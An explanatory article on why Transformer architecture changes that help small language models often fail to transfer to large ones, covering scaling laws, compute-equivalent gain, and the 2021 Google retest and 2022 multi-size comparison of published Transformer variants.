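# Why architectural improvements found at small scale often fail to transfer to large scale

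## Comparing architectures across scale

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way those operations connect. Nearly all large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, use some version of the Transformer architecture, and researchers have proposed many changes to it. They usually test a change on small models first because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Many changes that improve small models do not help large ones, or make them worse. Others keep their advantage, and a few help far more at large scale than the first tests suggested. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a measure that works across very different training budgets. They usually use compute-equivalent gain, which is based on scaling laws.

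### The Transformer and its training

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector, which has 512 entries in the paper's base model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made up mainly of an attention block and a feed-forward block.

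Attention moves information between positions in the text. In the sentence "She put the cup down because it was hot", attention can bring information about the cup to the position of "it". For every token, the block computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and each token receives the weighted average of the values.

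The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to 2,048 entries, sets the negative entries to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Both blocks add their output to their input, which is called a residual connection. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) explains that without residual connections, the layers multiply each other's effects, and signals vanish or explode as the stack gets deeper. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next.

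"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, contains an example of a design choice whose value depends on size. The Transformer divides each attention score by the square root of the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues noted that undivided scores do about as well as a rival scoring method when the vectors are short but worse when they are long, probably because large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small. A test on short vectors alone would therefore have shown no need for the division.

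The model's parameters, the numbers inside the blocks, start out random, and pretraining sets them. A training program runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to make each token that comes next more probable. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent. Later training stages turn the model into an assistant, but most work on architecture compares models by their pretraining loss.

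Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The base Transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, or twelve hours on eight graphics processors. The largest runs of 2026 use something like 10^26 FLOPs, about thirty million times as much. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, cites the 10^26 figure from a policy proposal.

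Nobody can try dozens of designs at large scale. If parameters and training data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run of a model with a billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single processor. Experiments, rather than the final training run, already make up most of the cost of developing a model. So laboratories rely on small-scale screening, in which they test many candidate designs on small models and pass only the best to larger tests. This practice assumes that the ranking among small models helps predict the ranking among large ones.

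### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grow, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, the curve usually takes this form:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss that a design reaches with training compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) identifies E with the entropy of natural text, so E depends on the data and not on the network. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) settled on 1.9 for a standard collection of web text. Other studies they list found values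 between 1.68 and 2.01, partly on other data.

The second term, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its height, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls. Exponents for language models are small, so even large increases in compute reduce the loss only slightly. With α = 0.1, doubling the compute removes about 7 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly a thousand times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns for model size and data separately, where each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent.

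The one-variable law follows from a law with two variables. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fits the loss as E + A/N^p + B/D^q, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, p and q are fitted constants. Compute C is about 6ND, so each compute budget has a best split between a larger model and more data. At that split, N grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and D as C^(p/(p+q)). Substituting these into the fitted law makes the reducible loss proportional to C^(−pq/(p+q)). With the fitted values p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, the exponent α is about 0.154.

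A fair comparison between architectures requires a good split of compute between model size and training data for each one. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models, but "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. A model trained with a poor split has a higher loss than its architecture could reach with the same compute, so a comparison can make the architecture look worse than it is.

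### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old design ends at a loss of 3.40 and a new one, trained with the same compute, ends at 3.34. It is hard to tell from the loss values alone how much this small difference matters, so researchers convert it into compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe how to do this for techniques that developers apply after pretraining. They measure performance with and without the technique at compute C, estimate the compute C′ that the system would need to match the improved performance without the technique, and define the compute-equivalent gain as C′/C. If the system would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

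Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at one scale, the scale of the paper that introduced the technique. Gundlach and colleagues made the gain a function of compute: if the old design uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). Under two assumptions, that both designs follow scaling laws and that they share the same irreducible loss, the function has a simple formula. Let the old design have coefficient a₁ and exponent α₁, and the new one a₂ and α₂. Write C_new for the compute with which the new design matches the old one. The losses are equal, E cancels, and what remains is

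a₁·C^(−α₁) = a₂·C_new^(−α₂)

Solving for C_new gives

C_new = (a₂/a₁)^(1/α₂) · C^(α₁/α₂)

and dividing C by this amount gives the gain:

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the two exponents are equal, compute drops out of the formula and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every budget. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. If it has the smaller one, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, after which the old design is better. On logarithmic axes, each design's reducible loss against compute is a straight line. The lines are parallel if the exponents are equal and cross if they are not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for scores on capability tests, where a constant gain shifts the line and a changed slope makes the gain depend on scale.

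Even a small difference between the exponents α₁ and α₂ can change the gain substantially at a much larger budget. If a new design has a gain of 1.5 at 10^18 FLOPs, a little under a third of the compute used to train the base Transformer in 2017, its gain at a budget of C FLOPs is 1.5 × (C/10^18)^(1 − α₁/α₂).

| Old exponent α₁ | New exponent α₂ | Gain at 10^18 | Gain at 10^21 | Gain at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
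| 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.080 | 0.100 | 1.5 | 6.0 | about 24 |
| 0.100 | 0.095 | 1.5 | 1.04 | about 0.7 |

In the middle row, the power is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2. Compute rises by a factor of a million, and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16, so the gain grows from 1.5 to about 24. In the bottom row, the power is −0.053 and the factor is about 0.48, so the gain falls to about 0.7 and the new design needs about 1.4 times the compute of the old one. This is a rank reversal, where the design that was better at small scale becomes worse at large scale. The lines cross near 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, about two thousand times the compute of the original test.

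At 10^18 FLOPs a researcher could not tell the three new designs apart. Each has a reducible loss about 4 percent below its baseline's, which with E = 1.9 is the difference between 3.40 and 3.34 from before. Even the reversal in the bottom row would be easy to miss, since the losses at 10^24 FLOPs are 2.29 and 2.28. A single measurement gives one point on the line but not the slope. Forethought points out that one test would be enough if a researcher already knew that a gain was scale-invariant. Otherwise, the researcher must test at many scales to find how the gain changes with compute. Forethought gives the example of a gain that grows from 2 at 10^15 FLOPs to 1,000 at 10^25. By the formula above, that requires an old exponent only about 27 percent below the new one, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of nearly that size between Transformers and the older LSTM networks.

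Studies disagree about how often real designs differ in their exponents. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published language models and concluded that changing exponents had contributed almost nothing to progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress up to 2023 to two gains that grow with compute. The historical data can hardly settle this, because newer models also used more compute, which makes it hard to tell a gain that grows with compute from a series of new inventions. Controlled experiments are better suited to the question, but those of Gundlach and colleagues used models below 30 million parameters, so the large gains are extrapolations. The two studies roughly agree that ordinary small improvements barely change the exponent. A Transformer without four of its standard later refinements had almost the same exponent as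 one with them.

The formula also fails if the two designs have different irreducible losses, because it assumes a shared E. The E terms then no longer cancel, and at very large compute the difference between them decides the comparison. Lourie and colleagues met this problem when they compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. With a shared E, one position stayed ahead at every scale. With a separate E for each, the other seemed to win eventually, but only far beyond the sizes they had tested. They trust such curves only near the data.

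A change that helps a small model may also make a large one fail to train. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found a significant improvement from the normalization scheme HybridNorm at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, all three training attempts with it broke down. Conversely, according to *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, normalizing the queries and keys inside attention has little effect on the loss of small models but is vital for keeping large ones stable. Its compute-equivalent gain would be close to 1 if measured on a small model.

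### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers say an improvement "does not transfer" when any of three things happens. Another team may implement the change in its own code, train a model of the same size, and see no benefit. The change may help on one task, such as predicting web text, but not on another, such as translation. Or it may help a small model but not a large one, even with the same code and task. Only this last failure concerns the shape of f(C).

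They also require different checks. A careful replication at the original size takes little compute, and it should eliminate any advantage that came from a weak baseline, a lucky random seed or a quirk of one codebase. But an advantage that shrinks with compute can survive any number of these replications, so detecting the shrinkage requires runs at several sizes.

Pretraining loss does not always predict how well a design performs on other tasks. Lourie and colleagues judge designs by this loss alone, based on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their losses are equal. Zhao and colleagues found exceptions. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but cut average accuracy on twelve tests by 16 percentage points. The exceptions mostly involve changes to the output of attention, so loss remains a reasonable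 measure for most other changes. For a new attention mechanism, however, a compute-equivalent gain based on loss can greatly overstate the benefit.

Researchers often cite evidence of one kind of failure as evidence of another. The study they cite most readily, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* by Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), examined transfer to other code and other tasks. Its standard model had 223 million parameters, and it did not test whether gains survive in larger models. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) were careful about this distinction in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and presented their work as an extension of the 2021 study to model scale. *Parameter Golf* (2026) cites the 2021 study as the most direct precedent on a different question, whether improvements still help in combination, although the 2021 experiments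 mainly compared one change at a time with a baseline.

Zhao and colleagues use "transfer" to cover code, tasks and scale together. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of 20 published changes beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. All 20 already had a published evaluation at half a billion parameters or more, so the difference in scale is only one possible reason for the disappointing results, along with differences in code, data and settings. Their step from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters tests scale more directly. Of the 12 changes they tried at the larger size, nine trained to completion, and all nine kept the direction of their effect, though the order among the helpful ones changed. The other three broke down in training, and of those only HybridNorm had been an improvement at the smaller size.

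## Google's 2021 retest of published Transformer changes

By 2021 researchers had published many changes to the Transformer, usually with experiments that showed an improvement, but the most widely used models stayed close to the 2017 design. Narang and colleagues at Google considered two possible explanations: that the original design left little to improve, or that the published gains depended on the particular code and tasks each paper used. To find out, they rebuilt dozens of the changes in one codebase and tested them under the same conditions.

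### One codebase and four tasks

The baseline had 223 million parameters, split between an encoder that reads the input text and a decoder that writes the output, with 12 layers in each. Unlike the 2017 design, it normalized the vectors before each block instead of after, and it represented word order by the distance between tokens.

The team trained each design on web text for 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens, or about 34 billion tokens. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so their losses cannot be compared with those of models that predict the next token. To measure chance variation, the team also trained each design five times for an eighth as many steps. The baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across these shorter runs.

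After pretraining, the team trained each model further on three tasks: the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, summarizing news articles, and answering factual questions from memory. For a fourth task, translating English to German, they trained each design from scratch.

The Google researchers kept the hyperparameters fixed and held either the parameter count or the number of operations close to the baseline's, with a few exceptions. For example, two designs trained badly with the standard optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the researchers used a different one for them.

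### What helped

Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Even that count is generous, since five of the 15 are versions of a single idea and several others led by about 0.01 or less. These are the results for the baseline and six of the variants:

| Design | Parameters | Steps per second | Loss after 65,536 steps | Final loss | Translation score |
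|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223M | 3.50 | 2.182 | 1.838 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 223M | 3.53 | 2.127 | 1.789 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 223M | 3.68 | 2.167 | 1.821 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100M | 3.18 | 2.135 | 1.758 | 26.81 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232M | 2.24 | 2.227 | 1.821 | 26.82 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257M | 2.65 | 2.403 | 2.047 | 17.03 |
| Universal Transformer | 84M | 0.88 | 2.406 | 2.053 | 23.91 |

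SwiGLU changes the feed-forward block. Instead of expanding the input x with one matrix and zeroing the negative entries, it multiplies x by two matrices in parallel, passes one result through a smooth function, Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), and uses it to scale the other result entry by entry:

ordinary block: max(0, xW₁)W₂

SwiGLU block: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

W₁, W₂, W and V are parameter matrices, the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Shazeer (2020) introduced this design and several similar ones in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. The design needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the block's inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and amount of computation the same.

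RMSNorm is a simpler version of layer normalization, the usual method. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) reported about the same results as layer normalization in 7 to 64 percent less running time. In Google's retest, RMSNorm ran about 5 percent faster than the baseline and also reached a slightly lower loss, an improvement the 2019 paper had not claimed.

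The Switch Transformer replaces a feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only one of them, so it had about five times the baseline's parameters but needed roughly the same number of operations. A mixture of softmaxes computes the final word probabilities as a weighted combination of multiple softmaxes (15 in this test).

Dynamic convolution replaces attention with a weighted average of each position's neighbours within a fixed window. The model computes the weights from the current token alone. The Universal Transformer applies the same block repeatedly, with the same parameters, until a learned rule stops it.

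Narang and colleagues sorted the successful changes into three groups. Some were small, such as RMSNorm or new activation functions (the standard one sets negative entries to zero). Others added parameters, like the Switch Transformer, or ran more slowly, like the mixture of softmaxes. The third group came from the codebase used for the retest. SwiGLU belongs to two of these groups. Shazeer, who also co-wrote the retest, had developed it in the code of T5, an earlier Google model, using the same layer sizes, training text and number of steps as the retest. SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041 in the original paper, from 1.677 to 1.636, and by 0.049 in the retest. The retest therefore replicated the gain but barely tested whether it carries over to other code.

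Most changes that helped in pretraining also helped on the other tasks. One exception was transparent attention, which adds weighted shortcuts between the encoder's layers. The model with this change had a final loss only 2 percent above the baseline's and translated slightly better, but it scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE against the baseline's 71.7.

The team also repeated the experiment with a different baseline, which learned a separate vector for each position in the text. Twelve of the 15 changes still gave a lower loss than this baseline. The three that did worse had beaten the first baseline by 0.011 or less.

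### Five explanations

Narang and colleagues listed five possible reasons why so few changes had worked. One was that their codebase was unusual, which they thought unlikely because a co-author of the original Transformer paper had written the implementation and other teams had set records with it. The implementation also scored 25.5 on translation, close to the original result of 25.8. Another possible reason was that the tasks were unusual, but they covered most of what people used Transformers for in language processing at the time.

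A third possibility was that the team had implemented the changes wrongly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. That leaves many of the changes unchecked, and the result for dynamic convolution is suspicious. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had reported a translation score of 26.9 on the validation data, level with attention, but the score in the retest was 17.03.

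One known difference is window width. Wu and colleagues widened the window from 3 positions in the first layer to 31 in the later ones, while the Google team used 9 throughout. This difference is unlikely to explain a loss of nearly ten points, because when Wu and colleagues tested a simpler convolution, widening windows scored only 0.3 points higher than a width of 3 everywhere. The cause could be a bug, a missing component or unsuitable training settings, so the result is weak evidence against dynamic convolution itself.

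The remaining two explanations were that the rival designs needed their own hyperparameters, and that improvements to the Transformer often fail to carry over to new code and new tasks. Narang and colleagues favoured the second, noting that few of the changes had come into wide use, as one would expect if the gains did not transfer. They advised researchers proposing a change to test it in several unrelated codebases and on varied tasks, keep hyperparameters fixed where possible, and report the average and spread of repeated runs.

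### Were the rivals badly tuned?

The main objection to the study is that it kept hyperparameters fixed. A learning rate that suits the baseline may be wrong for another design, making that design look worse than it is. Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement should work without delicate tuning, and that if the settings mattered so much, at least a few designs should have happened to work well with the ones used.

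The retest's settings came from T5, a fairly standard Transformer, so they probably favoured the baseline. They may also have favoured changes that Google researchers had developed under the same settings, and those changes did unusually well. This makes the argument from luck weaker than it would be if the settings had been arbitrary.

The team also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, by tuning it. They chose it because its inventors had reported better results than the standard Transformer and because it has many settings to adjust. With the standard settings, its loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the internal functions, the learning rate schedule and the width of the model. Only two did better than the standard settings. The best, which cut the repetitions from 16 to 2 and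 made the model slightly larger, reached a loss of 2.265, still well above the baseline.

This experiment gives some support to both sides. Tuning closed about three-fifths of the Universal Transformer's gap with the baseline, but the model still trailed. Tuning lowered its loss by 0.135, more than twice the largest lead any design had over the baseline at that stage of training. If tuning can change the loss that much, fixed settings could easily hide a real gain of 0.03 in a design that finished level with the baseline.

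The Universal Transformer was also an unusually hard case. Csordás, Irie and colleagues (2024), in *MoEUT*, explain that a model that shares one set of parameters among all its layers has far fewer parameters than a standard model of the same width, and that widening the layers to compensate takes too much compute. In the retest, the Universal Transformer had 84 million parameters and used almost four times the baseline's operations. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) also found that models with shared layers performed worse than standard ones.

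Csordás and colleagues overcame the parameter shortage by using experts in the shared layers. Their version slightly outperformed standard Transformers with the same number of parameters, up to a billion. The original design therefore needed a structural change, and tuning the learning rate could not have fixed it. Its failure is weak evidence about designs that had enough parameters and only needed different settings.

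### The precedent of the LSTM

Studies of an older kind of network, the LSTM, had already compared designs after tuning each one separately. An LSTM reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory, and learned gates control what it stores, erases and passes on. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard version with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. The study tried 200 random settings for each combination of design and task, for a total of 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time. None of the variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. But seven of the eight removed or merged parts of the network, so the study mostly showed which parts an LSTM can do without.

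Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two competitors, the Recurrent Highway Network and a design found by automated search. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. In earlier publications, a Recurrent Highway Network with 24 million parameters had reached 65.4, ahead of an LSTM of similar size at 69.0. After they tuned all three designs automatically, the LSTM reached 58.3 at 24 million parameters, the design found by search 59.7 and the Recurrent Highway Network 62.2. They considered a difference of 1.0 reliable.

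Tuning had reversed the ranking in favour of the older design, the LSTM. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had tuned it more thoroughly than others had tuned the LSTM, which is hard to avoid when developing a new design. Critics of the Google study therefore cannot assume that better tuning would have favoured the new designs. But the LSTM results come from small datasets, where performance depends heavily on regularization, the methods that keep a network from memorizing its training text. The LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network performed almost equally well on the dataset where regularization mattered least.

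### What became standard

SwiGLU and RMSNorm have since spread far beyond Google's code. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, which come from three different companies, among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds the more recent DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), all modern large language models use RMSNorm. This adoption is better evidence of transfer across codebases than the retest. Mixture-of-experts designs, which include the Switch Transformer, also became common in large models.

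Nobody predicted SwiGLU's success from theory. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

Later changes have a harder time showing a benefit because they are now tested against baselines that include these successful ones. When Zhao and colleagues tested newer changes in 2026, their baseline already included RMSNorm and SwiGLU, so a new feed-forward block had to beat one of the winners of the 2021 test. GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU that had also done well in 2021, showed no measurable advantage over that baseline at 1.2 billion parameters.

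### One model size

The 2021 study kept its baseline at 223 million parameters, so the changes that failed did so in new code and on new tasks, not at a larger scale. A change that made no difference at that size might help a much larger model, and SwiGLU's advantage might shrink in one.

The results cover two training lengths, which differ by a factor of eight in compute. From the shorter to the longer, SwiGLU's lead over the baseline in loss shrank from 0.055 to 0.049, while the Switch Transformer's grew from 0.047 to 0.080. The mixture of softmaxes was clearly worse than the baseline after the short runs but better at the end, and transparent attention fell from level with the baseline to 0.036 behind. The final losses come from single runs, so small shifts like SwiGLU's may be noise, but the changes for the mixture of softmaxes and transparent attention are much larger than the usual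 variation between runs. A team that had screened designs with the short runs alone would have rejected the mixture of softmaxes. A year later, Tay and colleagues tested several of the same designs at different model sizes.

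## Ten architectures compared at several sizes in 2022

Tay and colleagues kept the setup of the 2021 retest, including the training length, but varied model size. They trained more than 100 models and give the range as 15 million to 40 billion parameters, though the largest model in their main results has 29.6 billion. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on three collections of language tests: GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD.

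The plain Transformer came in five main sizes: tiny (16 million parameters), small (60 million), base (223 million), large (738 million) and XL (2.9 billion). The XL model used 53 times the compute of the tiny one. The team fitted a straight line to each design's results. The slope is roughly how much the loss falls when compute rises tenfold.

| Design | What it changes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | – | 0.54 |
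| Universal Transformer | Repeats one block with the same parameters | 0.50 |
| GLU | Uses a gated feed-forward block, closely related to SwiGLU | 0.49 |
| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the sequence of vectors as it moves up the encoder | 0.47 |
| Evolved Transformer | Mixes attention with convolutions, in a layout found by automated search | 0.44 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Combines several softmaxes to predict each word | 0.43 |
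| Lightweight convolution | Replaces attention with a weighted average of neighbours, with the same weights for every token | 0.32 |
| MLP-Mixer | Replaces the encoder's attention with a learned mixing of positions | 0.32 |
| Performer | Replaces the softmax in attention with a formula whose cost grows with text length instead of its square | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | Sends each token through one of many feed-forward blocks | 0.23 |
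| ALBERT | Uses one set of parameters for all layers and compresses the word table | 0.08 |

The plain Transformer had the steepest slope, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. Tay and colleagues concluded that designs close to the Transformer, such as GLU and the mixture of softmaxes, mostly keep its scaling behaviour, while larger departures change it. They advised against risking an expensive run on a design that drastically alters attention.

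### Gains at each size

The losses themselves give much detail that the slopes leave out. The numbers in brackets are compute-equivalent gains, calculated by interpolating between the plain Transformer's results. Because every model was trained on the same amount of data, these gains show how the designs compare as model size grows, but not as model size and data grow together.

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
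|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 (0.97) | 2.04 (0.83) | 1.79 (0.95) | 1.62 (0.64) | 1.55 (0.66) |
| GLU | 2.35 (1.26) | 1.97 (1.23) | 1.71 (1.37) | 1.56 (1.27) | 1.49 (1.04) |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 (1.20) | 1.98 (1.18) | 1.70 (1.48) | 1.56 (1.27) | 1.45 (about 0.7) |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 (0.37) | 2.23 (0.20) | 2.16 (0.08) | – |
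| ALBERT | – | 2.36 (0.45) | 2.28 (0.21) | 2.20 (0.07) | – |

The Evolved Transformer is the study's clearest rank reversal. Its loss was lower than the plain Transformer's at the tiny size (2.45 against 2.47) but higher at XL (1.55 against 1.49). However, the tiny Evolved model used 8 percent more compute, and that much extra compute would have lowered the plain model's loss by about 0.03. At equal compute, then, the two were about level at the tiny size, and the Evolved Transformer fell behind as size increased. At XL, the plain Transformer could match it with two-thirds of the compute. On SuperGLUE, the Evolved Transformer scored slightly higher at the tiny and small sizes, but at XL it scored 78.3 against the plain Transformer's 81.5.

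In its first tests, the Evolved Transformer's advantage had already seemed to shrink as models grew. Google Research's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* reported that it translated better than the original Transformer at every size, with the biggest improvement at about 7 million parameters.

The Performer was not the best architecture at any size. Its loss improved by only 2.7 percent from base to large, compared with 8.4 percent for the plain Transformer. The plain Transformer could reach the large Performer's loss with about a twelfth of the compute. The Performer's main benefit is that it needs fewer operations to process long texts, but the texts in this test were short enough that it saved only about 5 percent.

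Other substitutes for attention that use less compute can do well despite the Performer's failure. In *Complex KDA* (2026), newer recurrent models, and hybrids that combine recurrence with attention, had an advantage over a Transformer, but it shrank when small models trained on far more data than their size called for.

ALBERT got worse at language tests as it grew. From small to large, its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1 and its SQuAD score from 77.1 to 27.3, though its pretraining loss kept improving slowly. Because ALBERT shares parameters, the large version had only 34 million, but it used nearly as much compute as the plain model with 738 million. Tay and colleagues also shared parameters between the encoder and the decoder, which they thought might partly explain the poor scaling.

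The mixture of softmaxes had a lower loss than the plain Transformer at all five sizes. At XL, however, it used 76 percent more compute according to the operation counts, and a plain Transformer with that much compute would probably have done better. The count is a little puzzling, because the two XL models trained at almost the same speed, 1.2 and 1.3 steps per second. At the large size, where the counts are nearly equal, the mixture of softmaxes had a gain of about 1.27.

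GLU had a similar gain up to the large size and almost none at XL. Each size was run only once, so the drop at XL could be real or due to chance. GLU's fine-tuning scores were erratic. The large model did slightly worse than the base model on all three test collections, but the XL model beat the plain Transformer on SuperGLUE.

Some designs also did much worse on language tests than others with similar losses. The XL version of MLP-Mixer and the large plain Transformer both finished with a loss of 1.61, but MLP-Mixer scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE and the Transformer scored 78.3. Tay and colleagues note that these tests generally require the encoder to relate different parts of the input, which convolutions are poorly suited to do.

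### What the slopes measure

A steeper slope does not necessarily mean a larger scaling exponent. If a design follows the scaling law L(C) = E + a·C^(−α), its loss falls at this rate as the natural logarithm of compute rises:

−dL/d(ln C) = α·(L − E)

The slope therefore depends on both the exponent α and the reducible loss L − E. Suppose two designs have the same exponent and irreducible loss, but one needs less compute to reach any given loss. At equal compute, that design has a lower reducible loss, so its slope is flatter. GLU's slope is 9 percent below the plain Transformer's, which a 9 percent lower reducible loss would explain with no change in the exponent. Ranking by slope is thus biased against designs that already have a lower loss.

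The slopes also depend on which runs are fitted. A straight line through the plain Transformer's five main sizes has the published slope of 0.54. The same calculation for the Performer's four sizes gives 0.49, about twice the published 0.25, because its loss fell steeply between the tiny and small sizes. The published figure may include other configurations the team trained. The Performer's poor scaling is easier to see in its gains, which fell from 0.37 to 0.08 between the small and large sizes.

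### Training length, tuning and the Switch Transformer

Every model trained for the same number of steps, which at the retest's batch size is about 34 billion tokens. That is more than 2,000 tokens per parameter for the tiny Transformer but only 12 for the XL model. The study therefore did not compare the designs at their best split between model size and data. In the version published in 2023, Tay and colleagues said that fixing the amount of data kept such a large study manageable. They also expected the amount of pretraining data to matter less because they fine-tuned the models afterwards. The fine-tuning argument is a reasonable defence of the test scores, but it does not apply to the pretraining losses.

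The researchers who ran the 2022 comparison also acknowledged that some designs might work at larger sizes with settings they had not tried. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) show how much settings can matter in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They tuned the hyperparameters and the ratio of data to parameters separately for each design. One design normalizes the vectors at a few points in the stack and adds back the output of the first layers. With its own settings, the design's compute-equivalent gain over a standard Transformer rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.25 at 10^20. With the standard Transformer's settings, the improvement in the scaling exponent disappeared.

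Another of their designs deepens the network partway through training by copying its middle layers. The design's gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range. A run with eight times the largest compute used in the fits finished slightly below the predicted loss. These results contradict the idea that the plain Transformer always scales best, at least up to about 10^21 FLOPs.

Chen and colleagues also found that sharing parameters hurts much less than ALBERT's results suggest. A model that ran its middle layers twice with the same parameters needed 6 to 8 percent more compute than one with separate parameters, and the penalty did not grow with scale. The two results are compatible because ALBERT shares parameters across the whole network. Together they suggest that how much a model shares its parameters matters more than whether it shares them at all.

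The Switch Transformer shows how one bad run can skew the assessment of an architecture. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled the largest version in a "pretty sub-optimal way" and that readers should not judge the whole family by it. It had 48 layers and 128 experts, but its vectors still had 768 entries, the same as the base model's. Its final loss was 1.62, worse than the 1.56 of a version with about half the compute.

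A line fitted through all five listed Switch models has a slope of 0.36, but leaving out the largest model raises the slope to 0.50. The published slope of 0.23 is therefore poor evidence about the design. Mixture-of-experts models later became standard, and in 2026 *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* used one as the baseline for a newer design.

Small tests can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. Tay, in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, warned that a change might look neutral in a small model but bring out new abilities in a large one. One remedy would be a tournament that tests every idea at 100 million parameters, then at 1 billion and 10 billion, dropping the weakest each time. Tay thought this could take far too much compute. It would also eliminate ideas that help only at the larger sizes.

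### Narrowing gaps in machine translation

Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation* that differences between architectures shrink as translation models grow. They compared encoder-decoder models with models that process the source text and its translation in a single stack of layers. They scaled the encoder-decoder from one to 26 layers in each half and built single-stack models with matching numbers of parameters.

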